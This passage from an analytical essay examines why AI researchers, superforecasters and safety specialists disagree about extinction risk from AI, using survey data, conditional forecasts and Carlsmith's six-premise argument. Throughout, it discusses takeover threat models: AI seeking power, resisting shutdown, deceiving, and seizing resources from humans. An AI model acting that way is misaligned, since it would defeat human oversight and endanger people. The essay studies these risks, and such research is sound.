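| Likely or quite likely (29%) | Disaster from loss of control (51%) | 0% | 15% | 29% |
| At least about even (53%) | Extremely bad effect of HLMI (38%) | 0% | 20% | 38% |
| At least about even (53%) | Disaster from loss of control (51%) | 4% | 27% | 51% |

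These ranges are too wide to confirm or rule out a strong link. But the same arithmetic guarantees that some people hold one view without the other:

- Only 29% called the explosion argument likely, while 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. So at least 9% of researchers gave that much risk without thinking the argument likely. They make up about a quarter of everyone who gave at least 10%. With the loss-of-control question, the figure rises to 22% of researchers, or over two-fifths of those who gave at least 10%.
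- At least 15% of researchers gave the argument an about even chance or better but put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%. With the loss-of-control question, this minimum falls to 2%.

Only 299 people judged the argument, so the shares who accepted it have a margin of error of five or six points. Even with that margin, all of these minimums except the 2% are probably above zero.

People in the first of these groups can still fit the growth explanation. Suppose someone gives the explosion argument a 50% chance of being right, thinks an explosion would bring a 20% risk of disaster, and sees no other danger from AI. Their overall risk estimate is 10%, and all of it depends on the explosion, even though they don't call the argument likely. The second group is a bit more informative. Its members take an explosion seriously but aren't very worried, as we'd expect if risk estimates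 also depend on beliefs about AI goals or human defences.

### What the public data could add

AI Impacts has much better information than these limits, because everyone who got an explosion question in 2023 also got the question about HLMI's effects and one of the extinction questions. Its anonymized data are public, so anyone could compare the risk estimates of people who accepted the explosion argument with those of people who rejected it. Since 299 people judged the argument, a correlation would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.11, which is precise enough to distinguish a strong link from none.

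Grace and colleagues don't report such a comparison, and Kauk used only the extinction answers. The closest published remark is about timelines. In a Slate Star Codex post on the 2016 survey, Scott Alexander noted that past research had found short timelines and high risk estimates to be "only modestly correlated". He added that someone can expect AI very soon and think it perfectly safe, or expect it much later and think preparation urgent. This is some evidence that expecting AI early isn't the main source of disagreement, but it doesn't cover beliefs about fast takeoff or recursive self-improvement.

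Grace and colleagues compare some groups of respondents on both timelines and risk, but the comparison is weak evidence at best that people who expect HLMI sooner see more risk. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else did, and their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 10%, against 5% for researchers from Europe and North America. But on the question about HLMI's effects, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every region, and the Asian group gave extremely good outcomes a higher chance than the others did (15% against 10%). People educated in different countries also differ in many ways besides their timelines.

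Even a strong correlation between the explosion answers and the risk answers would not settle the main question. AI Impacts didn't ask for conditional forecasts of the risk with and without an explosion, so nobody can apply the substitution test to its data. Adding two questions to a future round would fix this.

### What researchers think of speed and of other people's fears

A 2023 survey question gives indirect evidence about whether researchers see speed as the problem. It asked 675 of them which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. If most researchers saw rapid progress as the main danger, we might expect a majority to prefer slowing down. However, they may have been weighing the danger against benefits such as better medicine,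 and few probably expected an explosion within five years, given that their combined forecast put a 50% chance on HLMI arriving by 2047.

AI Impacts also asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research. In 2023, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) sorts the misunderstandings that 74 respondents described in their own words that year:

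- 13 said that people underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate of progress.
- 11 mentioned the idea that AI will control us or come into conflict with us.
- 10 said that people overestimate what AI can already do.
- 5 mentioned the expectation of sudden or surprising events.

When these researchers explained why other people worried too much, they cited timelines more often than sudden change. This gives some support to the view that beliefs about progress separate the worried from the unworried, although the relevant belief would be about AI arriving early more than about an explosion. But respondents were guessing about other people's reasoning, and their answers are ten years old.

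### Low response rates

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't answer its survey. If researchers who worry about AI were more likely to take part, the results would overstate how common such worries are.

Grace and colleagues reply that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, but an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to over 20,000 people. AI Impacts also tried to attract people with no special interest in the subject. It offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and its email invitations described the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress. But the emails linked to earlier surveys, so recipients could have found out more.

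To check for bias, the survey team compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to respond than the average person contacted. Among those who did respond, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, close to the 58% among all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among respondents who had spent at least twenty years in their field.

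Only about 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed campaigners probably didn't dominate the survey. But people who find the subject silly might have ignored the email, and comparing the citations or employers of respondents and non-respondents wouldn't reveal that.

For testing the growth explanation, bias in the overall level of worry matters less than bias in the link between worry and expecting an intelligence explosion. If worried people were twice as likely to answer, whatever they thought about an explosion, the survey would overstate worry but could still show roughly whether the two beliefs go together. The problem would be more serious if people who held both beliefs were especially keen to respond, because the survey could then overstate the link.

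### Answers that depend on the wording

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in wording greatly change the answers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI, which is defined by tasks, by 2047. When they asked the same about every occupation, the date was 2116, even though an occupation is arguably just a collection of tasks. They say they don't know why the dates differ so much. The expected wait for HLMI also drops from 34 years to 17 when respondents are asked for the year it reaches a given probability, instead of its probability by a given year.

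These inconsistencies could affect the explosion answers too. AI Impacts reports that in 2016 the median respondent asked directly about HLMI gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, but people asked about particular jobs thought it would take 50 years for machines to be able to replace AI researchers. Machines that do every task better than people should already be able to do AI research. Someone who pictures HLMI arriving before AI can do that job has a good reason to doubt that an explosion will follow within two years. Their low answer might come from picturing a weaker kind of HLMI than the question describes, rather than from doubts about recursive self-improvement.

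For very small probabilities, the wording can matter even more. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were almost a million times lower after seeing the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers might react similarly, though Grace and colleagues think technical training could make these researchers less susceptible.

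Grace and colleagues add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, whereas practice with small probabilities should have lowered them. This fits the 2025 survey of AI experts, in which those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. But the size of the difference is unclear, because two tables in the journal article conflict. In one, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. The other gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of the same people gave over 10%. The difference is smaller for the extinction questions, with medians of 9% and 5%. Grace and colleagues also point out that people may think about the subject a lot because they were already worried.

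### Expertise in AI and expertise in forecasting

Grace and colleagues accept that researchers can publish good papers on machine learning without being skilled at predicting what society will look like in 2050. They cite research in which subject experts forecast poorly, and they note that their respondents disagree so widely that many of them must be wrong. But they argue that averages of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, and that AI researchers know the technology and how it has developed. They recommend using the survey alongside other evidence, such as trends in AI progress, economic models and the judgments of professional forecasters.

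This defence is stronger for questions about AI's abilities than for questions about extinction. Whether AI research will speed up once AI does most of it at least partly concerns the respondents' own work. But whether people would notice a dangerous system and stop it in time depends on governments, companies and armies, which AI researchers may understand no better than other people do. Even if most of the researchers turn out to be wrong, the survey can still be useful evidence about why they disagree, because poor forecasters can report their own beliefs accurately.

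### Other surveys that cover both speed and risk

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an earlier survey that AI Impacts drew on for its own questions, also asked about both subjects. The experts surveyed expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI. They put the chance that this would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three, a figure that includes outcomes much milder than extinction. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the mean chances of a bad outcome and an extremely bad one add up to a similar figure, 27%.

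A February 2026 survey covered a much more specialized group, leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. It included questions on both timelines and risk, and 59 respondents agreed to make their answers public. They mostly agreed about timelines. Half of them placed the date by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving between about 2032 and 2037. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the middle half of the comparable dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The questions used different definitions, and AI advanced a lot between the two surveys, but the range is probably narrower mainly because the summit's participants came from one community.

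These 59 people differ so little about when AGI will arrive that their timelines can't explain much of whatever disagreement they have about risk. But a weak correlation among them wouldn't show that timelines are unimportant in other groups, just as a study of professional basketball players might find little connection between height and skill. Comparing them with ordinary AI researchers would provide a wider range of timelines but bring back the selection problem from the 2023 collaboration.

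## Goals, human defences and trust in argument

If people disagree about AI extinction risk mainly because they disagree about AI's goals, the gap should be widest for disasters that AI causes on its own. It should be narrower when a person supplies the motive. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants in the 2023 collaboration about both, and report these medians:

| Cause of human extinction by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio |
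|---|---|---|---|
| AI acting intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI acting unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People misusing AI | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |

AI acting on its own accounts for about 97% of the percentage-point difference. The skeptics thought misuse slightly more likely to end humanity than a deliberate act by AI, while the concerned group thought a deliberate act by AI 24 times more likely than misuse. The skeptics also gave a 4% chance that misuse would cause a large fall in human well-being by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 2%.

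Someone who wanted to wipe out humanity with AI would still need a system powerful enough to do it and a society that failed to stop them. So the 17-fold ratio roughly measures how far the groups disagree about those two things, and the much larger ratios probably come from disagreement about AI's goals and whether people could control it. But beliefs about takeoff speed could also contribute, because a superintelligent system acting for itself might be far more capable than any a terrorist could obtain.

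### How common dangerous goals would be

The skeptics accepted that an AI could have dangerous goals, but saw no strong reason to expect those goals rather than others. Gus thought a superintelligent AI might be just as happy doing pure mathematics all day. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes, but no society has tried to kill them all.

The concerned participants replied that an AI wouldn't need to hate people, or even think about them much. Riley expected a system with the wrong goals to take energy and materials from humans, remove any who resisted, and kill others as a side effect of huge building projects. This prediction relies on instrumental convergence, which the skeptics thought possible but unproven. Dean argued that deception uses resources and makes a system perform worse. Ash noted that predators choose their fights carefully because violence is risky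 for the attacker too.

Stella, a concerned participant, doubted that limiting AI's goals would solve the problem. She argued that even a system with a limited goal can have reasons to seek power, and that someone will eventually build a system with an unlimited goal. The limits on the other systems may prevent them from stopping it.

They also disagreed about whether AI would pick up human values in training. One skeptic expected it to, because it learns from human data and would descend from earlier systems that had done the same. Stella replied that a model can copy what people do without copying the thinking behind it, much as a person can predict an animal's behaviour without simulating its mind. Such a model might act very differently in situations unlike its training.

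For this step, Gus gave a 15% chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction, and suspected that a few other skeptics would find that high. Gus's overall risk estimate was about 0.5%. If Gus became certain that AI would seek extinction and changed nothing else, the overall estimate would rise to at most 3.3%. So doubts about AI's goals lower Gus's estimate by a factor of about seven, and doubts about the other steps lower it by a factor of about thirty.

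### Whether killing everyone would stay hard

Many of those other doubts were about whether an AI would have the means to kill everyone. Gus thought an all-out nuclear war could well kill 60% of people but was unlikely to kill 99.99%. Claire mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 people that can only be reached by air or sea. Ike mentioned that more than seven million people in rural Papua New Guinea live by subsistence farming.

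The concerned group thought a superintelligent AI could change the world first, for example by making people less spread out, and could invent weapons nobody has thought of. Wesley pointed out that the Papua New Guinea example might not count as survival, because the collaboration's definition also covers an economic collapse lasting a million years. Blake answered that people were unlikely to stay that poor for so long.

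We can estimate how much this matters from the forecasts of AI killing more than 60% of humanity, for which the median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics. If we assume that every existential catastrophe starts with a disaster on that scale, we can divide each group's final estimate of existential catastrophe by its median to get the chance that such a disaster would become an existential catastrophe. That chance is about 63% for the concerned group (20 ÷ 32) and 12% for the skeptics (0.12 ÷ 1).

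If the skeptics adopted the concerned group's 63%, their risk estimate would rise to about 0.6%. That would close only 2.5% of the percentage-point gap, but it would cut the ratio between the two groups' estimates from 167 to 32. If the concerned group adopted the skeptics' 12%, their estimate would fall to 3.8%, closing about four-fifths of the gap. But they would still see a 32% chance of AI killing most people if the event those probabilities refer to happened, so the two sides would hardly agree about how dangerous AI is.

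Wesley and Blake reached a similar point on a video call. Blake put the chance of an AI catastrophe far short of extinction at 1.5% and the chance of extinction at 0.1%. Wesley concluded that they disagreed mostly about how soon AI could do such damage. Blake called the disagreement "a mix", and thought people underestimated how much human diversity would slow any attempt to kill everyone.

### Whether society would respond in time

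The skeptics expected companies and governments to take safety seriously. Kim became more confident of this after seeing how much attention governments gave ChatGPT and GPT-4. Blake thought people had a much stronger collective instinct for self-preservation than the concerned group believed. The concerned participants worried about incentives. Zoe argued that countries will find it harder to agree on safety measures if they expect AI to bring great wealth or strategic advantage. Teshi called the leading labs reckless for not taking even straightforward precautions.

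Beliefs about society's response changed some participants' risk estimates during the project. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited regulation or growing official and public concern. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. This is better evidence than most of the conditional forecasts, because these participants actually changed their estimates. It also casts some doubt on those forecasts, since concerned participants had often predicted that particular policies would barely affect their estimates.

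Four of the questions about events by 2030 concerned AI's goals or human defences. Each cell in the last two columns gives the median risk if the event happens, then the median risk if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Risk, concerned | Risk, skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a solution in principle | 5% | 5% | 2% / 23.82% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
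| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% / 17.78% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.89% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

Alignment here means making AI pursue the goals people intend. "Seeking power" included hacking, manipulating people, taking over a bank account or resisting shutdown.

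In the substitution test, giving the concerned group the skeptics' probability closes about 14% of the gap for the question about the disabled AI and 9% for the one about the war. The two questions closest to self-improvement close 3% and 5%. Substituting beliefs about goals and defences therefore closes slightly more of the gap, but most of it remains. These were all ten-minute forecasts, and at most eight concerned participants answered any one question, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

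On the war question, which isn't about AI progress, the concerned group's risk estimate would roughly double, presumably because countries at war would be less careful with AI and less able to cooperate. The question about lethal technology mattered only to the skeptics. If they accepted the concerned group's 40% chance, their risk estimate would rise by over a third, but this would close less than 1% of the gap between the groups.

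The alignment question is different because the groups already agreed on the probability of a solution but disagreed about how much it would matter. A solution would cut the concerned group's median from 25% to 2%, leaving the groups less than two percentage points apart. The concerned group's estimates therefore depend heavily on alignment being unsolved. A lack of self-improvement by 2030 would leave their median at about 21%, but self-improvement could still come later, while a solution to alignment would presumably last.

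The skeptics' median would stay at 0.1% even with a solution, although seven of the ten who answered would lower their own estimates at least slightly. There are several possible reasons for this:

- About half of the extinction risk the skeptics saw came from misuse, which an aligned AI might still allow.
- Experts chosen by the concerned side would decide whether the solution counted, and the skeptics didn't especially trust them.
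- Some skeptics already expected people to solve alignment before AI became dangerous.

### Six premises and where the estimates part

A separate project asked superforecasters about goals and defences step by step. In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, split the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and multiplied their probabilities. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later had superforecasters review the report and estimate the probability of each premise. They worked alone, then discussed the questions as a team and made final updates in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2023) gives both sets of numbers. In the table below, the last two columns show the product of the probabilities up to and including each premise.

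| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith, so far | Superforecasters, so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: people can build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands the value of power | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build it | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that don't seek power than ones that do but seem worth using | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
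| High-impact failures: some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| Disempowerment: nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe: this loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Over the first three premises, the superforecasters were twice as pessimistic as Carlsmith. They expected capable AI sooner, thought people were more likely to want it, and thought alignment would be harder. Their low overall estimate came entirely from the last three premises, especially disempowerment, where their figure was an eighth of his.

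Replacing the superforecasters' timelines with Carlsmith's would lower their total risk estimate slightly, from 0.21% to 0.17%. Using his probability of disempowerment instead would raise it to 1.7%. These superforecasters were less worried mainly because they thought people would contain the damage, not because they expected slower progress towards powerful AI or thought safe AI would be easy to build.

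Takeoff speed could still matter. The timelines premise covers only early arrival, and someone might give disempowerment a 5% chance because they expect AI to improve slowly enough for people to fix each failure before the next. Nobody asked the superforecasters how their answer would change if takeoff were fast, so these figures are evidence against early arrival as an explanation, but not against every belief about rapid capability growth.

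The last premise is that permanently losing power to AI would be as bad as destroying humanity's future. Carlsmith considers this largely a question of ethics, so two people who predict the same events could still disagree about it. Without this premise, the totals are 5.4% and 0.5%, so a tenfold gap remains.

The superforecasters' answers aren't fully consistent. When asked for the overall probability directly, they gave 1%, about five times what their separate answers imply. They also gave an 80% chance that AI of the kind in the first premise would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of AGI by then. The definitions differ, though perhaps not by enough to explain the gap. They gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070.

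Carlsmith changed his own views only a little in response. Few of the superforecasters' written arguments persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on such long-range questions. But he reasoned that if higher estimates would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him somewhat less so. He also suspected that successful forecasters may be best at weighing considerations, which is hard to convey in a written argument.

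### Steps to extinction or steps to survival

Splitting an argument into premises can itself lower the probability people give its conclusion. When judging each premise, they may forget to assume that the earlier ones are true, or may be reluctant to give any single premise a probability near 100%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. In an online discussion of his draft, *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith agreed that this was a concern, but added that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. He included an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises.

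Other people thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate of existential risk from power-seeking AI was far too low. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, said so in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. A commenter on the draft report objected that 5% means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence". Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10% a year later, according to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report.

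That commenter and the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration started from opposite default outcomes. The skeptics listed everything that had to happen for humanity to go extinct and multiplied the probabilities, a method that Teshi, a concerned participant, called "default-success". Teshi and many others in the concerned group listed everything that had to happen for humanity to survive, which Teshi called "default-failure".

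An estimate of extinction risk can depend almost entirely on whether extinction or survival is treated as the outcome that requires several steps. Someone who knows too little to judge any of the steps might give each one a 50% chance. If extinction requires five steps, its probability is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If survival requires five steps instead, the probability of extinction is about 97%.

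The two calculations can't both be right about the same five steps. If extinction requires all five to go wrong, one success prevents it. So part of this disagreement is about the world rather than about how people reason. People have many chances to correct mistakes if they can always switch an AI off, but they may have none once it has escaped their control.

Carlsmith's project gives a rough idea of how much the format matters. The superforecasters' direct estimate was five times the one he got by multiplying their answers, but still only a fifth of his own 5%. The medians in the 2023 collaboration began 250-fold apart, so an effect of this size could explain some of that ratio but far from all of it. Asking the same people to multiply in both directions would be a better test, but nobody seems to have done it.

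The two groups also disagreed about which claim needed defending. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The skeptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within a century, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary to claim that humans would be fine alongside something much more intelligent, given how many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

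Wesley compared humanity to a driver whose car is getting harder to control because of an engine fault. In this comparison, a forecaster who knows only that the driver hasn't crashed yet will predict a safe journey. Blake thought the comparison reasonable up to a point, but said forecasting extinction by 2100 was like predicting a crash between mile 1 and mile 1.1.

Blake also admitted that current safeguards seemed inadequate and that better ones might not arrive in time. Wesley couldn't see how this fitted with a risk of one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was reserving most of the probability for outcomes nobody had imagined. Wesley objected that there was no reason for nearly all of those outcomes to be good. They ended the call without settling this, and Wesley thought it accounted for most of the difference between their forecasts.

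### Whose change of mind would count

For each group, the most informative of all the questions about events by 2030 was whether its own peers would change their minds:

- The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median skeptic's risk estimate would be 1%, and otherwise 0.02%.
- The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would say they had halved their risk estimates. If so, the median concerned participant would go down to 6%, and otherwise up to about 32%.

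Participants had limited trust in the other side. The question about alignment researchers had no value of information for the median skeptic. Gus explained that these researchers think so differently that if they couldn't persuade Gus now, there was little reason to follow them later. The concerned group trusted the other side somewhat more, and its median would rise to 28% if superforecasters became more worried.

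Rosenberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the disagreement goes beyond facts about AI. The result is consistent with that, but a simpler interpretation is that a change in your peers' views would reflect everything they had learned by 2030, including developments nobody thought to ask about. The answer to a question about one benchmark or one law is unlikely to be as informative. Rosenberg and colleagues also think that most participants treated their peers' views as evidence of this kind, rather than simply deferring to them.

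The skeptics would put the risk at 1% in a world where the typical superforecaster put it at 5% or more. This may be because the institute chose forecasters with unusually low estimates for the skeptic group. No event in the study would raise the skeptics' median above 1.3%, the figure for two separate incidents in which AI killed increasing numbers of people.

### Tools, agents and podcast guests

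Evidence from other groups can help check whether worldviews matter outside this small study. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. Most of the people Field contacted had published at NeurIPS, a large AI conference.

Field found that their beliefs tended to come in two bundles. People with the "controllable tool" view thought that AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always switch it off, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and they thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. But when Field compared professions, safety researchers and academics disagreed much more about some of these beliefs than others. The figures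 are average answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exaggerate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 1.70 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.64 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.32 |
| Current machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 1.17 |
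| Future AI will be tools without goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 0.52 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 0.36 |

Academics were nearly as likely as safety researchers to expect AI to have dangerous drives, but they were much more confident that people could switch it off and that it was far away. This survey therefore supports explaining the disagreement by beliefs about defences more than by beliefs about goals, and gives some support to explaining it by beliefs about early arrival. However, the safety researchers' averages are all exact sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them answered, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship.

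Field suspects that much scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But knowing about instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated (−0.23) with agreeing that people exaggerate the risks, so either answer explains only about 5% of the variation in the other. Respondents may also have been worried before they read about safety.

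Field had each respondent read a short passage, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. None of the passages moved opinions much. This fits the idea of stable worldviews, but a few minutes of reading is a weak test. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded. Field also didn't ask for a probability of extinction, so the answers can't be used to measure how much of the gap between people's probability estimates each belief explains.

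The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues offers another way to check whether worried people put unusual trust in long theoretical arguments. If they do, their arguments should be longer or rely on different kinds of premises. In a version from September 2026, the researchers used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects from Lex Fridman's interviews. Pessimistic conclusions had 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones had 5.47. Once the researchers accounted for topic, both sides also used a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. Someone who distrusts long arguments in general would therefore have almost as much reason to reject the optimists' arguments as the pessimists'.

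The researchers compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that about 82% contradicted each other. Forecasts made up 11% of the premises but 26% of the basic disagreements. Claims about current facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of those disagreements. Both sides mostly accepted the same facts about AI today but drew different predictions from them.

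Judging by the leading arguments they found, podcast guests disagree about both capability growth and AI goals. Twelve pessimists argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would pursue a future with no place for humans. Ten optimists argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Beliefs about capability growth may therefore matter more in public debate than in the 2023 collaboration, where most skeptics expected powerful AI this century.

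This study is limited because its guests come from one podcast and most of the pairs never spoke to each other. Guests also may not have said on air what persuaded them. About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the speaker left unstated and the models had to infer. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but this check did not test how well the models classified disagreements.

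### Whether a worldview explanation can be tested

Rosenberg and colleagues introduce worldviews as what might be left if two groups agree about most AI developments but still disagree about the risk. A worldview defined this way explains nothing, because any part of the gap between the groups that other questions did not close would count as worldview, and no result could count against that explanation.

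The explanation can be tested if it also predicts that people who give low estimates for AI will give low estimates for other unprecedented disasters. The similar ratios for nuclear war and AI in the 2022 tournament give this some support, but the specialists in the two subjects were mostly different people, and each group may have been worried about its own subject. Everyone in the tournament forecast several risks, so a better test is whether the same people gave consistently high or consistently low estimates across those risks.

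Worried people might also trust long arguments only when the subject is AI. Wesley said comparisons with past events were "less appropriate in this domain", and denied starting from the view that humanity was likely to die out this century. Wesley thought it would take something extraordinary to knock humanity off course, and that AI was extraordinary enough. Several concerned participants also had strong public records on short-range forecasts, where relying on past frequencies usually works well. They evidently knew how to reason as the skeptics did and had decided that AI was an exception.

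If that is typical, the two sides may have much the same habits of judgment but disagree about whether AI is like earlier technologies. Their views on this overlap with their beliefs about rapid capability growth, since AI might be an exception in large part because machines could become far more intelligent than people.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by showing both groups multi-step arguments from unrelated fields, such as old predictions in economics or medicine whose outcomes few people remember, and asking how likely each conclusion was. If the concerned group gave higher probabilities there too, their trust in argument would be a general habit, and researchers could use the known outcomes to check whether it made them more accurate. If the groups gave similar answers, the difference would be specific to AI. Rosenberg and colleagues propose similar research, including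 on whether professional training or personality plays a part. They noticed that the skeptics were more likely to finish their tasks on time, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to experience.

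## Whether faster progress than expected raised estimates

Since 2022, AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected. If risk estimates follow beliefs about rapid capability growth, people surprised by this progress should have raised their estimates. Checking whether they did is a separate test from conditional forecasts, because it uses what people thought after an event instead of what they predicted they would think.

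How much more worried they should be depends on the person. If someone's conditional forecasts stay the same, then:

change in risk = change in chance of growth × (risk if growth happens − risk if it does not)

If Alice raised her probability of transformative growth by ten percentage points, her risk estimate would rise by about nine points. The same change would raise Lena's by 0.2 points. Someone whose risk estimate stays flat may therefore be like Lena, or may have barely changed their growth forecast. They may also have become more worried about growth but less worried about how governments would handle it.

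### Two rounds of the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts ran its second survey in summer 2022 and its third in October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between. The dates below are the years by which the respondents' combined forecast gives a 50% chance.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median view of the explosion argument | About even chance | About even chance |
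| Median risk of extinction or disempowerment from AI | 5% | 5% |
| Median risk of the same through loss of control | 10% | 10% |
| Gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | 48% | 38% |

The 13-year shift in the HLMI date in little more than a year is large, given that the date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 tasks in both rounds, and the expected dates came forward by one year on average, though 11 moved later.

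The median risk estimates didn't change, and fewer researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. This is evidence against expecting AI sooner making people much more worried. But respondents estimated the effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) on the assumption that it would exist, with no deadline. Moving the forecast for HLMI from 2060 to 2047 should therefore raise the estimate only for someone who thinks HLMI is more dangerous if it arrives earlier.

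The survey also provides little evidence about takeoff, because researchers' views on an intelligence explosion stayed the same. If those views drive risk estimates, we would expect the estimates to stay the same too. Medians may also fail to show small changes, since people tend to answer with round numbers such as 5% and 10%.

A bigger problem is that AI Impacts surveyed different people each time. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four venues added in 2023 had similar opinions to the rest, so the wider recruitment probably doesn't explain the shift in timelines. But AI risk was much more prominent in the news by late 2023, which may have changed who responded.

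Because the surveys used separate samples, they can't show whether the people who shortened their timelines are the ones who changed their risk estimates. If faster progress made half of all researchers more worried while new government attention reassured the other half, the median risk estimate could stay unchanged even though beliefs about growth had strongly affected half the field. AI Impacts would need to survey the same people twice to detect such an effect.

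### Why estimates fell after GPT-4

The 2023 collaboration followed the same people, starting a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Over the next two months, six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their risk estimates and none raised them.

Three of the six participants cited policy responses. One lowered their estimate from 25% to 20% because influential people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking more about regulation and concluding that the EU and US would probably adopt regulation that "meaningfully reduces risk". The third was the participant who went from 60% to 30%.

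Two of the other three had different reasons. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. The other moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not count as an existential catastrophe. The third gave no explanation.

Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another changed theirs only to correct a typo. According to Rosenberg and colleagues' figures, the group's mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, although its median rose slightly.

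The people most worried about AI became slightly less worried during a period of obvious progress, but this doesn't show that the progress itself reassured them. GPT-4 was already available when they made their first forecasts, so those forecasts probably reflected any alarm it had caused. The new development in April and May was the reaction of officials and the public. An impressive model can make people expect faster capability growth and also prompt a response that makes that growth seem less dangerous, and the second effect seems to have been larger here.

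### Who underestimated AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. Four were about AI results that arrived sooner or scored higher than most participants expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
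|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
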